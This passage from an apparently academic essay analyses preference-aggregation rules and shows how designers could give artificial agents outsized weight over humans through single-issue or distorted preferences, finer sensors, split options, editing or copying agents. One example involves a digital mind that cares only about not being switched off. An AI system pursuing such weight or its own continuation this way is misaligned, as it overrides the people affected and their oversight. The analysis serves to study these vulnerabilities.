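|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, best against worst | 1 | 3.46 | 4 | 3 |
| Agent favouring 50% of options | 1 (1) | 2 (0.58) | 2 (0.5) | 2 (0.67) |
| Agent favouring 10% | 1 (1) | 3.33 (0.96) | 10 (2.5) | 5.56 (1.9) |
| Agent favouring 1% | 1 (1) | 10.05 (2.9) | 100 (25) | 50.5 (16.8) |
| Agent favouring 0.1% | 1 (1) | 31.6 (9.1) | 1,000 (250) | 500.5 (167) |

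Two-level preferences that favour half the options do well under range normalization but count for less than the human's under all three alternatives. Single-issue preferences, which favour a small share of the options and are indifferent among the rest, count for more than the human's once that share falls below about 9 percent under variance normalization, 21 percent under mean-difference normalization and 25 percent under median-deviation normalization. The agent's stake relative to the human's grows without limit as the share shrinks. An agent that favours one option in a million has a stake 289 times the human's under variance normalization and 250,000 times under median-deviation normalization.

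Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord originally favored these rules because they penalize an even split. They compare "Bipolar" theories, which sort options into two clusters, with "Outlier" theories, which rate most options about the same and a few as extremely good or extremely bad. In their view, range normalization gives Bipolar theories too much power, and the three alternatives reduce it. But the reduction depends on how evenly the options divide, so a theory that forbids only very rare acts would gain weight under variance normalization, even though it also has just two categories.

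An agent with a rare concern looks more like a Bottom-Heavy theory, which places most options close to the bottom and a few far above, or its mirror image, a Top-Heavy theory. This pair is used mainly to test for symmetry, since a fair rule should put a theory and its inversion on the same scale. Variance normalization and its two relatives pass this test, so an agent that hates 1 percent of the options has exactly as much weight as one that loves 1 percent.

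A designer could exploit two other proposals that fail the symmetry test. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli suggested dividing by the distance between the average and the best option. Armstrong writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that this version appeals to him most, because an agent tries to move from a random outcome to the best one. An agent that hates 1 percent of the options and is indifferent among the rest has an average of 0.99 and a maximum of 1, so its stake is 1/0.01 = 100. The human's full-range stake is 2, so the ratio is 50 to 1. An agent that loves 1 percent of the options would have about half the human's stake. Sen's version, which divides by the distance between the average and the worst option, reverses the two results.

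Changing the definition of distance can't remove the reward for rare concerns without bringing back something close to range normalization. A general measure of distance raises each deviation to some power *k*, averages the results and takes the *k*th root. Setting *k* to 1 gives median-deviation normalization, 2 gives variance normalization, and letting *k* grow without limit leads to range normalization. When *p* is very small, the agent's stake is approximately (1/*p*)^(1/*k*). A larger *k* makes the stake grow more slowly as *p* shrinks, but it still has no limit. At *k* = 4, an agent that favours 1 percent of the options has a stake of only 1.2 times the human's full-range stake. However, the ratio for an even split rises to 0.67, and it approaches 1, its value under range normalization, as *k* increases further.

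### Ordinary disputes

In an ordinary dispute, which spans a tenth of the human's utility range, her stakes fall to 0.35 under variance normalization, 0.4 under median-deviation normalization and 0.3 under mean-difference normalization. The designed agent's stakes stay the same, so every ratio in the table grows tenfold. An agent that favours 1 percent of the options then ties with 29, 250 and 168 humans under these rules, respectively.

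The designed agent therefore still outweighs one human, even with the penalty for an even split. If half the town's plans include a car park, the developer's agent from the previous section ties with ten residents under range normalization and with 5.8 under variance normalization. If the developer could predict which plans would reach the final vote, an agent that favoured only those plans would do much better.

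Compared with range normalization, variance normalization protects people best when they have many separate concerns. Suppose a resident cares equally about a hundred independent yes-or-no questions, one of which is the car park. The car park accounts for a hundredth of her range, so the developer's evenly split agent ties with 100 such residents under range normalization. Most plans settle about half of her questions the way she wants, so her standard deviation is only a twentieth of her range. Under variance normalization, her stake in the car park is therefore 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, while the agent's is 2, so the agent ties with only ten residents. With *n* concerns, the agent ties with *n* residents under range normalization and √*n* under variance normalization.

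The heating controller can gain weight in the same way. Suppose it accepts only one of twenty equally likely temperature settings and is indifferent among the other nineteen. Its stake is 1/√(0.05 × 0.95) = 4.6, and it ties with 13 people for whom the temperature is an ordinary dispute. Its manufacturer didn't need to guess which dispute would arise, because people install heating controllers where the temperature is in question every day.

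### What the agent gives up

An agent with a single concern gains weight on it by giving up any say on everything else. With 100 options, variance normalization makes the squared distances of each agent's utilities from their average add up to 100. For the human with evenly spaced preferences, no option accounts for more than 3 of that 100. For an agent that favours one option and is indifferent among the rest, the favoured option accounts for 99. If two options are picked at random, there is a 98 percent chance that this agent is indifferent between them.

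Some voting systems make this trade deliberately. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which each voter receives the same number of credits and casting *x* votes on an issue uses *x*² credits. With 100 credits, a voter can cast one vote on each of a hundred issues or ten votes on a single issue. The system is meant to protect a minority that cares strongly about an issue from a majority that hardly cares. Variance normalization has a similar effect, except that a formula allocates the budget based on the agent's preferences. Anyone who approves of this effect for a person with one overriding concern needs a reason to object to it for a machine with one overriding concern.

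Whether the trade is a good one on average depends on how one measures influence. When two options come up at random, the average squared stake under variance normalization is 2 for every agent. The average stake, however, is 0.20 for the agent that favours 1 percent of the options and 1.15 for the human, so by this measure the agent loses most of its influence by concentrating its preferences. Under mean-difference normalization, both have an average stake of 1. Under median-deviation normalization, the agent's average stake is 1.98 and the human's is 1.33, so the agent has more influence both in its chosen disputes and across all disputes together.

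Under variance normalization, the developer needs to know something about the agenda, because an agent that favours one particular plan has great weight only if that plan reaches the final vote. If the council replaces it with a plan that has a slightly different car park, the agent is indifferent between the new plan and a park, so it does not help the developer.

### Building an agent without knowing the dispute

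Several authors have noticed that variance normalization discourages exaggeration. Armstrong reports that Cotton-Barratt showed it resists strategic distortion "in certain circumstances", if the other utility functions aren't known in advance, but Armstrong adds that he didn't fully understand the point. Samuel Merrill III had proposed the same rule for elections in 1988, as standard-score voting. Accurate Democracy's *Standard-Score Voting System* reproduces the passage, in which a voter has utilities of 100, 70, 50 and 0 for four candidates and considers all possible close contests equally likely.

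Merrill scores a ballot by multiplying its gap between two candidates by the gap between them in the voter's real utilities, then averaging over the six pairs. On a fixed scale from 0 to 100, an honest ballot scores 3,533 and a two-level ballot of 100, 100, 0 and 0 scores 4,000. Standard-score voting divides each ballot by its standard deviation, which is 36.4 for the honest ballot and 50 for the two-level ballot. The honest ballot then scores 97.1 and the two-level ballot 80. A ballot of 100, 0, 0 and 0 would score only 69.

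The general result follows from a standard inequality, and it applies to designed agents as well as to ballots. Suppose a designer with utility function *u* builds an agent with utility function *v*. Assume that the agent's influence is linear, meaning that its chance of tipping a dispute from *y* to *x* is proportional to its normalized utility for *x* minus its normalized utility for *y*. This is roughly true of one agent among many whose preferences are unknown. Tipping the dispute is worth *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*) to the designer. If every pair of options is equally likely to come up, the designer's expected gain is proportional to the average of

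(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)) (*v*(*x*) − *v*(*y*)) / *s*(*v*),

where *s*(*v*) is the spread by which the rule divides. This average equals 2 cov(*u*, *v*)/*s*(*v*), where cov is the covariance, the average product of the two functions' deviations from their means. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that

cov(*u*, *v*) ≤ *σ*(*u*) *σ*(*v*),

with equality only if *v* represents the same preferences as *u* (apart from the case in which one of them is indifferent among all options). Under variance normalization, *s*(*v*) is *σ*(*v*), so the gain can never exceed 2*σ*(*u*), and the designer achieves this maximum by giving the agent the designer's own preferences. Any other design loses value in proportion to how far its correlation with those preferences falls below 1.

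Range normalization has no such property. With the agent's utilities confined to the interval from 0 to 1, the covariance is the average of (*u*(*x*) − *m*) *v*(*x*), where *m* is the designer's mean utility. The designer maximizes this by setting *v* to 1 wherever *u* is above *m* and to 0 wherever it is below. Merrill's voter has a mean utility of 55, and the ballot that earned 4,000 splits the candidates at that value.

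The same formula gives the value of other designs, shown in the next table for a designer with evenly spaced preferences who has no idea which dispute will arise. A value of 1 means the agent is as useful to the designer as one with the designer's own preferences.

| Agent's preferences | Range | Variance | Median deviation | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the designer's | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
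| Favours the designer's top 50% | 1.5 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Favours the designer's top 1% | 0.06 | 0.17 | 1.49 | 1 |

Median-deviation normalization gives even an ignorant designer a reason to build an agent with a single concern. The ties under mean-difference normalization arise only because the designer's utilities are evenly spaced. With the utilities of Merrill's voter instead, an agent that only separates the worst candidate from the other three is worth 11 percent more than one with the voter's own preferences. Of the four rules, only variance normalization gives an ignorant designer no reason to distort the agent's preferences, whatever the designer's own preferences are, which is a better argument for it than mathematical taste.

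However, the ignorance must be of a particular kind, in which disputes arise with the same probabilities that the rule uses to calculate the variance. Quadratic voting relies on a similar assumption. Georgescu and colleagues cite a proof by Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl that the quadratic price is the only one that leads to the choice with the highest total utility, provided that voters agree on the chance that an extra vote will change the outcome. Merrill notes that when some contests are more likely than others, the best ballot may no longer be proportional to the voter's utilities.

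In a large election with good polls, the assumption fails badly. Smith (2005), in *Strategy in Range Voting and COAF voting systems*, models a voter who has seen a poll and whose squared scores must add up to 1. As the number of voters grows, a near-tie between the two frontrunners becomes overwhelmingly more likely than any other near-tie, so her best ballot gives 1/√2 to the frontrunner she prefers, −1/√2 to the other and 0 to everyone else. The same reasoning applies to variance normalization, which also fixes a sum of squares.

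Smith's ballot suggests a stronger design than an agent that favours one option. With 100 options, an agent that loves *x*, hates *y* and places every other option exactly halfway between them has a stake of √200 ≈ 14.1 in a dispute between *x* and *y*. An agent that only loves *x* has a stake of 10.05. The agent that also hates *y* ties with 41 humans in an ordinary dispute.

Between complete ignorance and a reliable poll, the best design is a compromise. If the designer expects a dispute between *x* and *y* with probability *t*(*x*, *y*), the agent's utility for each option *x* should be proportional to

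Σ *t*(*x*, *y*) (*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)),

summed over all the other options *y*. With equal probabilities, this gives back the designer's own preferences. With all the probability on one pair, it gives Smith's ballot.

Even a vague suspicion about which dispute will arise is enough to make distortion worthwhile. Suppose a designer with evenly spaced preferences over 100 options thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the dispute will be between two particular options near the middle of the list, a tenth of the range apart, and that otherwise any pair could come up. The formula puts one of these options about two standard deviations above the agent's average and the other about two below. The agent's stake in that dispute is 4, compared with 0.35 for an undistorted copy of the designer's preferences, so it ties with between 11 and 12 humans. This uses only 8 of its 100 points, and its stakes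 in disputes between any of the other 98 options shrink by just 4 percent. Under range normalization, the designer could have moved the two options to the top and bottom of the scale, giving the agent ten times the stake of an undistorted copy without weakening it in those other disputes.

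## Changing the option set or the smallest noticeable difference

So far the designer has shaped only the agent's preferences. But the rules measure range, variance and every other kind of spread over a list of options, so anyone who can change the list can change an agent's weight without changing its preferences. An older measure, the smallest difference an agent can notice, doesn't depend on such a list, but the designer can change that difference too.

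### One decision at a time, or all of them together

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call a rule narrow if it measures spread separately within each decision, and broad if it measures spread across all the decisions that might arise. They take both terms from Sen. Their proof that every narrow rule can produce cyclic choices needs only three options and three sets of preferences, held here by ten agents.

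| | Four agents | Three agents | Three other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With only two options, every measure of spread reduces to the gap between their utilities, so every agent counts the same. B therefore beats A seven to three, C beats B seven to three, and A beats C six to four.

Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore pick the winner. If A faces B first and the winner then faces C, the group chooses C. It chooses A if B faces C first, and B if C faces A first.

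When the ballot holds only two plans, a narrow rule limits the developer's agent to the weight of a single vote, but the developer can still increase that weight by changing which plans are on the ballot. Suppose the residents rate a park at 10, a car park at 9 and a waste incinerator at 0, while the agent wants only the car park. With just the park and the car park on the ballot, every stake is 1 and two residents outvote the agent. If the developer gets the incinerator added, even with no chance of it winning, narrow range normalization shrinks each resident's stake in getting the park rather than the car park to 0.1, and it takes eleven residents to outvote the agent.

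A broad rule averages the spread over all the sets of options that might come up, so it needs a probability for each set. If these probabilities were current estimates, they would change with the evidence, and the agents' weights would change with them. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord point out that a decision-maker could then have to choose A while knowing they would afterwards wish they had chosen B. They propose instead using the decision-maker's fundamental prior, which is the set of probabilities the decision-maker would start from before taking in any evidence.

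A fixed prior prevents a developer from shifting the scale by flooding the council with proposals, though it can help a designer who distorts an agent's preferences. Under variance normalization, such distortion gains nothing if disputes arise with the same probabilities that the rule uses, but a prior that ignores all evidence will rarely match what a council actually votes on. Suppose the prior puts car parks in one plan in a thousand, but the council argues about them every spring. An agent that wants only a car park then has a stake of 31.6 in each dispute. Current estimates that put a car park in half the plans would cut this stake to 2.

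Estimates that include the council's own likely choices also cause a problem when the council is certain what it will choose. Every other option then has a probability of zero, so each agent's utilities have zero spread, and the normalization rule would have to divide by zero.

It is also unclear whose prior to use for a group, since its members have different priors, while a person weighing moral theories has only one. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply that anyone who combines the preferences of people with different beliefs has to settle on one set of probabilities, because otherwise the group's preferences can't both be coherent and respect unanimity. That seems right, but in a broad rule the probabilities determine how much each member counts, as well as what is likely to happen, so members have a reason to dispute them even when they agree on the facts.

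The same paper concedes that broad rules are much harder to apply, since applying them requires knowing roughly where an option falls among all possible options. It sets this difficulty aside because its aim is a standard of what is right rather than a procedure. A town that used such a rule would need the procedure, and whoever carried it out would have considerable discretion. One commenter under *Intertheoretic utility comparison* warns that rules that enumerate every possible action are often unworkable or open to "adversarial enumeration". The commenter thinks some form of variance is probably best, because it can be estimated from a sample. The estimate still depends on what the sample is drawn from.

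### Splitting an option into versions

In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong compares five rules by whether two kinds of redundant detail, duplicate options and irrelevant distinctions, affect them. An option is a duplicate if every agent rates it exactly the same as another option on the list. A distinction is irrelevant if it separates circumstances that don't differ in any way anyone cares about.

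| What the rule divides by | Unaffected by duplicated options | Unaffected by irrelevant distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (range) | Yes | Yes |
| Best minus average | No | Yes |
| Average minus worst | No | Yes |
| Mean difference | No | No |
| Standard deviation (variance) | No | No |

A small example with four equally likely options, A, B, C and D, shows how much duplication can matter. The agent favours only A, and the human favours B and C equally. Under variance normalization, the formula for single-issue preferences gives the agent a stake of 2.31 in a dispute between A and B and the human a stake of 2, so two such humans outvote the agent.

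Now someone splits C and D into ten versions each that differ only in the ink colour of the plans. The agent favours one of the 22 resulting options, so its stake rises to 4.80. The human favours B and the ten versions of C, which is still half the list, so her stake remains 2. Outvoting the agent now takes three humans. With a thousand versions of each, the agent's stake would be 44.8 and outvoting it would take 23 humans.

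The other rules react in their own ways to the same ten-way split.

| Rule | Agent, 4 options | Agent, 22 options | Human, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 2.31 | 4.80 | 2 |
| Mean difference | 2.67 | 11.5 | 2 |
| Median deviation | 4 | 22 | 2 |
| Average minus worst | 4 | 22 | 2 |
| Best minus average | 1.33 | 1.05 | 2 |

Residents could also split options. If they divide A into ten versions and leave C and D as they are, the human's stake under variance normalization becomes 2.77 and the agent's 2.37, so one human is enough to win. These splits don't change either side's preferences or add any new proposals for the town.

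The natural remedy is to merge options that no one tells apart. This fails if anyone cares about ink color, so a developer who wants to keep all 22 options can build one more agent with a slight preference for blue ink.

Fixed probabilities are a better remedy. If C keeps a probability of a quarter however many versions it has, each of its ten versions gets a fortieth, and the split changes no one's stake. But someone has to choose C's probability. Plans for the town might be sorted by what they put on the empty lot, what they cost, or which streets they close, and each way of sorting suggests different probabilities. Armstrong suggests in passing that the probabilities might depend on how complex a policy is. In that case, a designer could build an agent that wants only one very complex plan. The plan would have a tiny probability, which would give the agent a very large stake.

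Drawing irrelevant distinctions between circumstances can increase an agent's weight under variance normalization. Suppose the council must decide in advance what it will do in a dry summer and in a wet one, which are equally likely. An agent cares only whether the fountain runs in dry summers, and a resident cares only whether the market has a roof in wet ones. Each option is a complete policy, and both have a stake of 2 in getting their way. The person drafting the policies then divides dry summers into four equally likely kinds, based on some feature of the evening sky. There are now sixteen possible patterns for the fountain, and fourteen of them run it in some kinds of dry summer but not others. The agent's utilities therefore cluster around the middle, so its standard deviation halves and its stake doubles to 4. A proposal to give up the fountain in return for the roof would have been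 a tie before the change, but now the agent blocks it.

Range normalization is not affected, because the agent's best policy still runs the fountain in every dry summer and its worst policy still never runs it.

Sensitivity to the list of options isn't a fault in itself. In *Individual and Social Welfare*, Pearce (2021) calls it "an unfortunate idea" to impose Arrow's independence condition, which would forbid such sensitivity, on every ethical method of combining preferences. The kindergarten example supports him, because the added options show how little one more toy matters to each child. But under variance normalization, adding ten versions each of C and D in different inks more than doubles the agent's stake without providing any information about how much anyone cares.

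### The options of a mind that people can pause or edit

For a human, a reasonable list might range from illness and poverty to health and comfort, and people would probably agree on much of it. What belongs on the list is less clear for a mind that its owners can pause, copy from a backup, rewrite or run at another speed.

Some of these possibilities multiply options. Suppose half of a town's plans keep a digital mind running, the other half switch it off, and half of each group include a clinic. The mind cares only about staying on, and a resident cares only about the clinic, so under variance normalization each has a stake of 2. If the mind has a speed control with a thousand settings, and each setting counts as a separate option, every plan that keeps the mind running becomes a thousand plans, and only one plan in 1,001 switches it off. The mind's stake in staying on rises to about 32,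 enough to outweigh fifteen such residents, while the resident's stake is still 2. The mind gains this only if it is indifferent to its speed. Its designer can arrange that, and the manufacturer decides how many settings the control has.

Running faster can also reduce a mind's weight. Suppose a broad rule averages variance over every decision an authority could make for its members. The mind and a human each face a hundred decisions a day that matter only to them, and they care about these decisions equally. If the mind runs a thousand times faster, it faces 100,000 such decisions a day, and its average variance becomes a thousand times the human's. In a dispute where they once had equal stakes, the human's stake is now about 32 times the mind's (the square root of 1,000). If the authority weighted decisions by the hours they cover, instead of counting them, the two would remain equal. No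 fact about the mind or the human determines which method is correct.

A different difficulty arises if a plan can include rewriting the mind so that it loves whatever the town chooses. Such a plan may be terrible by the mind's present preferences, but every plan with a suitable edit gets the top score by the preferences the mind would have afterwards. Under those later preferences, the spread of the mind's scores depends on how many edits the drafter thought to list. The people who built the mind are often best placed to write that list, since they know which changes are possible.

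### Counting noticeable steps

In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a unit that doesn't depend on any list of options. The unit is the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can perceive, and he held that it should count the same for everyone.

Standard utility theory has no place for this unit, because it assumes that agents respond to any difference in utility, however small. Real people don't. One grain of sugar makes no difference that a coffee drinker can taste, and neither does the next grain, but enough of them together do. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce built a theory of choice on this observation in 1956. In his model, a person prefers *x* to *y* only if

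*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*) > *δ*,

where *δ* is the just noticeable difference. Psychologists commonly set it at the smallest difference that a person identifies correctly 75 percent of the time. Like the range, *δ* scales with the unit of *u*, so dividing by it gives a stake, counted in noticeable steps.

Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, derive this rule from a condition they call Consistency. If a change affects only what Mira has, the group must prefer the change exactly when she does. The group has a threshold of its own, *δ*₀, so an improvement on the edge of what Mira can notice must also be on the edge of what the group can notice. The same is true of Tom. One step for either of them therefore raises the group's utility by *δ*₀, no matter what everyone else has, and adding up the steps gives

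*W*(*x*) = *c* + (*δ*₀/*δ*₁) *u*₁(*x*) + … + (*δ*₀/*δ*ₙ) *u*ₙ(*x*),

where *c* is a constant. Each individual's weight is proportional to the inverse of their threshold. The formula holds exactly for options that are a whole number of steps apart for everyone. Between those points, the theorem guarantees only that the group's utility rises smoothly with each person's.

The rule matches some widely shared moral judgments. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016), an earlier draft of the work, describes two colleagues who both want the parking space next to their building. Jim uses a wheelchair and Bob can walk. Having to climb two stairs is below Bob's threshold but well above Jim's, so Jim should get the space. The rule also favours giving money to the poor. By Weber's law, which psychologists have known since 1834, the smallest noticeable change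 is roughly proportional to the starting amount. If people notice a change of 2 percent in what they have to spend each day, an extra ten dollars is worth 35 noticeable steps to someone with ten dollars and about 2.5 to someone with two hundred.

### An agent with finer senses

Suppose a human can distinguish 256 levels between her worst and best options, and an artificial agent can distinguish 65,536 over the same range. Recording that many levels takes 8 binary digits for the human and 16 for the agent. The human has 255 steps between levels and the agent has 65,535, so the agent counts for 257 times as much as she does. With 32 digits, it would count for nearly 17 million times as much.

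This agent could want exactly what the human wants, in the same proportions, and range and variance normalization would then give the two equal weight. Its finer discrimination multiplies its stake in every dispute, whereas a single-issue agent under variance normalization gains weight on its issue only by losing influence on others.

Single-issue agents, by contrast, do badly at first. The developer's agent distinguishes only plans with a car park from plans without one, so its choices reveal a single step, while an ordinary dispute is worth about 25 steps to the human. The designer could get around this by giving the agent preferences over gambles. An agent that always picks the better chance of a car park, even when the chances differ by only one in 65,535, shows 65,535 steps between no chance and certainty. Argenziano and Gilboa deliberately leave gambles out of their model, so their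 theorem doesn't determine whether those steps should count.

The 2016 draft sets aside "the messy issue of manipulability" in a footnote to the parking example. Argenziano and Gilboa briefly argue in their discussion that the rule is hard to cheat. People can pretend to be less sensitive than they are, but this lowers their weight, and nobody can pretend to tell apart two things that they can't. This is a good answer to the worry about lying, but it doesn't address a builder who fits an agent with a finer sensor, because the agent would then pass every test without pretending. They also mention that a social planner could ignore the evidence about individuals and ascribe utility functions to them. Ascribing the same sensitivity to everyone would remove the agent's advantage, but it would also remove Jim's claim to the parking space.

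Argenziano and Gilboa discuss people whose sensitivity changes. In their example, one of two bottles of wine is exquisite, and only a connoisseur can taste much difference between them, so the rule gives her the better bottle. They agree that this seems unfair, because she may owe her palate to years of expensive wine. They propose counting future steps too. It can then be worth giving the layperson good wine now, so that society later has two "jnd-producing engines" instead of one. Among humans, this is an appealing argument for education. By the same reasoning, a group that includes machines should replace coarse sensors with fine ones wherever the upgrade adds more steps than it sacrifices, and then direct resources to whichever agents have the finest sensors.

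### Whether one agent's step equals another's

Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz proposed a version of the rule in 1952. Osborne dismisses it as a fallacy in a footnote in *Interpersonal Comparisons* (1978), citing a 1957 book by Luce and Howard Raiffa. Osborne's own argument is that measurement can record a comparison but can't create one. For example, the number for one steel rod's length may be larger than the number for another rod's weight, but that doesn't make the length greater than the weight.

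Osborne's example of the rods doesn't quite apply here, because changing the unit can reverse a comparison of length with weight but can't change a count of noticeable steps. Argenziano and Gilboa are right that the count is a fact about each individual, but it doesn't establish whether a step for one individual matters as much as a step for another. Similarly, a thermometer marked in hundredths of a degree has more marks than one marked in whole degrees, but the extra marks don't mean the room is hotter.

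The count also depends on the 75 percent convention. Argenziano and Gilboa note that one could choose any probability above one half, and that a person's threshold presumably shrinks towards zero as the required probability approaches one half. If the human's errors follow a bell curve, lowering the requirement from 75 to 51 percent makes the human's threshold about 27 times smaller. An agent that never confuses two neighbouring levels has the same threshold either way, so its advantage over the human falls from 257 to about 10. A designer would therefore have a strong interest in keeping the requirement at 75 percent.

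Edgeworth gave no argument for treating the steps as equal, and called it "a first principle incapable of proof". The best defence comes from the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, who derives it from a majority condition, under which *x* is better for society than *y* if at least half the population prefers *x* to *y* and nobody prefers *y* to *x*. (Ng adds a small proviso for odd numbers.) A change is therefore an improvement if half the people can notice a gain, even if everyone else suffers a loss too small to notice.

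Suppose a change gives half the residents a gain, and the other half a loss, exactly at the limit of what they can notice. Slightly larger gains would raise welfare and slightly larger losses would lower it, so if welfare varies smoothly, the change must leave it the same. Two such changes in a town of four residents have the following effects, measured in steps.

| | Resident 1 | Resident 2 | Resident 3 | Resident 4 |
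|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second change | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Total | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Neither change affects welfare, so a two-step gain for resident 1 must exactly offset a two-step loss for resident 4. The same holds for any other pair, so steps count equally for everyone.

Ng's condition is hard to object to among humans with similar senses, but easier to object to in a group made up of the human with 255 steps and the agent with 65,535. Suppose a change takes slightly less than one step from the human and gives the agent slightly more than one of its own. Under Ng's condition, this makes society better off, because she notices no loss and the agent notices a gain. The same is true of each further change of this kind, yet after 255 of them she has gone from nearly her best option to nearly her worst, while the agent has moved up by 0.4 percent of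 its range.

Argenziano and Gilboa criticize the condition for allowing things to be taken from people who won't notice, which they say has "a feeling of deception". They designed Consistency to apply only when everyone but one person keeps exactly what they had. Ng replies that only the starting points differ. Both lead to the same sum, and by that sum, a transfer from someone who doesn't notice it to someone who does is an improvement, after allowing for side effects such as weaker incentives. Ng also points out that Consistency is compelling only if people care only about their own goods. That assumption fails for a town plan, which everyone shares, though Ng argues that the condition can be restated to cover such cases.

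Ng can resist giving extra weight to an agent with finer senses. Edgeworth's unit was an increment of pleasure, whereas a just noticeable difference can be a fact about what an agent can tell apart, and Ng regards happiness as the only thing that is valuable in itself. On this view, 65,536 levels in a memory register aren't 65,536 increments of pleasure, and a better sensor adds no weight unless the agent feels more. But this view gives up what Argenziano and Gilboa most wanted to establish, that choices alone are enough to compare individuals, because an agent that feels every one of its steps could make exactly the same choices as an agent that feels nothing.

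## Copies and the counting of agents

A normalization rule fixes how much one agent counts and takes the number of agents as given. If a developer adds *k* copies of an agent with utility function *v* to a town whose residents have utility functions *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, the total becomes

*W*(*x*) = *u*₁(*x*)/*s*(*u*₁) + … + *u*ₙ(*x*)/*s*(*u*ₙ) + *k* *v*(*x*)/*s*(*v*).

The spread *s*(*v*) depends only on what the agent wants, so the thousandth copy adds as much weight as the first. This holds for every rule that normalizes each agent separately, and for a count of noticeable steps. Börgers and Choo's anonymity condition requires it, because a rule that treats all agents alike can't give a copy less weight for being a copy.

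Copying an agent multiplies the weight its design gives it. The agent that wants a car park ties with ten residents, so a thousand copies of it tie with ten thousand residents. Under variance normalization, a thousand copies of the agent that favours 1 percent of the options tie with about 29,000 humans in an ordinary dispute.

Under variance normalization, a designer who has no idea which dispute will arise gains nothing by distorting an agent's preferences, but two undistorted copies are worth twice as much to the designer as one. Copying also removes the protection against catastrophe that range normalization otherwise offers. Three residents could stop one agent designed to favour torturing them, but it would take 2,001 residents to stop a thousand copies of it.

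### Heavier agents and more numerous ones

Shulman and Bostrom put copying first on their list of routes to super-beneficiaries. Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that this confuses the efficiency of a single being, which the term describes, with the total well-being of a population. A large population of digital minds may have more well-being in total even if no one of them is more efficient than a human and the group as a whole is no more efficient than humanity.

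The same distinction applies to normalized preferences. A thousand agents with the preferences of an ordinary resident have a stake of 0.1 each. Together they outvote 999 residents, although no single agent outweighs a resident. Residents who lose to the single agent that wants a car park can complain that the scale exaggerates its concern. Residents who lose to a thousand ordinary agents can complain only that they are outnumbered. They are more like villagers outvoted by a city, and a different scale wouldn't help them. Residents who lose to a thousand copies of the car park agent can make both complaints. If the scale were corrected so that each copy counted as one resident, the copies would still have the weight of a thousand residents.

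Copies are also the one case where preferences are easy to compare across minds. A commenter under Mathers's post points out that anyone who accepts comparisons within a single mind should accept them between two identical brains. So an exact copy cares about something just as much as the original does, and we don't need a normalization rule to establish this. If the copy is a separate subject, it is hard to see why only the original should count.

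### Clones and false names

Voting theorists have studied two problems that resemble this one. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, recalls running for class treasurer at age twelve against Michelle. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, who split Michelle's vote, and he won by 13 votes to 12 and 11. Tideman defines candidates as clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them or level with them. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether some member of the clone set wins, or whether any particular candidate outside it wins. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, note that near-duplicates are easy to enter when the candidates are drafts of a text or AI models in a public ranking.

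These clones are candidates rather than voters, like the plans that differed only in the colour of their ink. Tideman shows that the alternative vote, which repeatedly eliminates the weakest candidate and transfers that candidate's votes, is independent of clones. But anyone who could supply a majority of the voters would still win every election held under it.

A closer match is false-name manipulation, in which one participant poses as several. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, give the example of a global election for the "New Seven Wonders of the World", where an online voter needed only an email address. They call a rule false-name-proof if nobody gains by using more than one identity. Majority rule is not false-name-proof, because if one person prefers A and two prefer B, the first can invent two more voters and win. Summing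 normalized utilities isn't either, since with only two options it amounts to majority rule.

False-name-proof voting rules have few other merits. For two options, the best rule Conitzer and Yokoo offer is to choose an option if every vote supports it and otherwise flip a coin. If a hundred people prefer A and one prefers B, A wins only half the time. With more options, the best rule picks two at random, ignoring the votes, and then applies the same procedure to those two. In *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that a rule that picks a winner without a lottery can't treat all the options alike if it is false-name-proof and never rewards anyone for abstaining.

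The analogy between false names and copies fails because a hundred copies may be a hundred subjects. When one person votes under a hundred false names, a single vote already represents that person's interests, so discarding the other ninety-nine loses nothing. The same difference affects practical defences against false names. Conitzer and Yokoo describe attempts to build a memory test that a person can pass once but not twice, because the first attempt interferes with the second. A hundred copies could each pass it once, since none of them remembers the others' attempts, and if they are separate subjects, a hundred is the correct count.

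### Whether an exact copy is a further subject

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two streams of experience (Duplication) or share one (Unification). Bostrom defends Duplication mainly by describing what Unification would imply. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world. In an infinite universe, which Bostrom thinks quite likely, every possible human brain state occurs somewhere whatever anyone does, so nobody could then ever cause any pain. A brain might also stop producing experience because it had entered a state that some distant brain had already been in.

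Bostrom could find only one published defence of Unification, by Arnold Zuboff, who imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps matching pieces until the brains have changed places. Zuboff argues that since you never moved at any one step, you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom answers that there was a stream of experience at each end throughout, whichever brain we say has moved.

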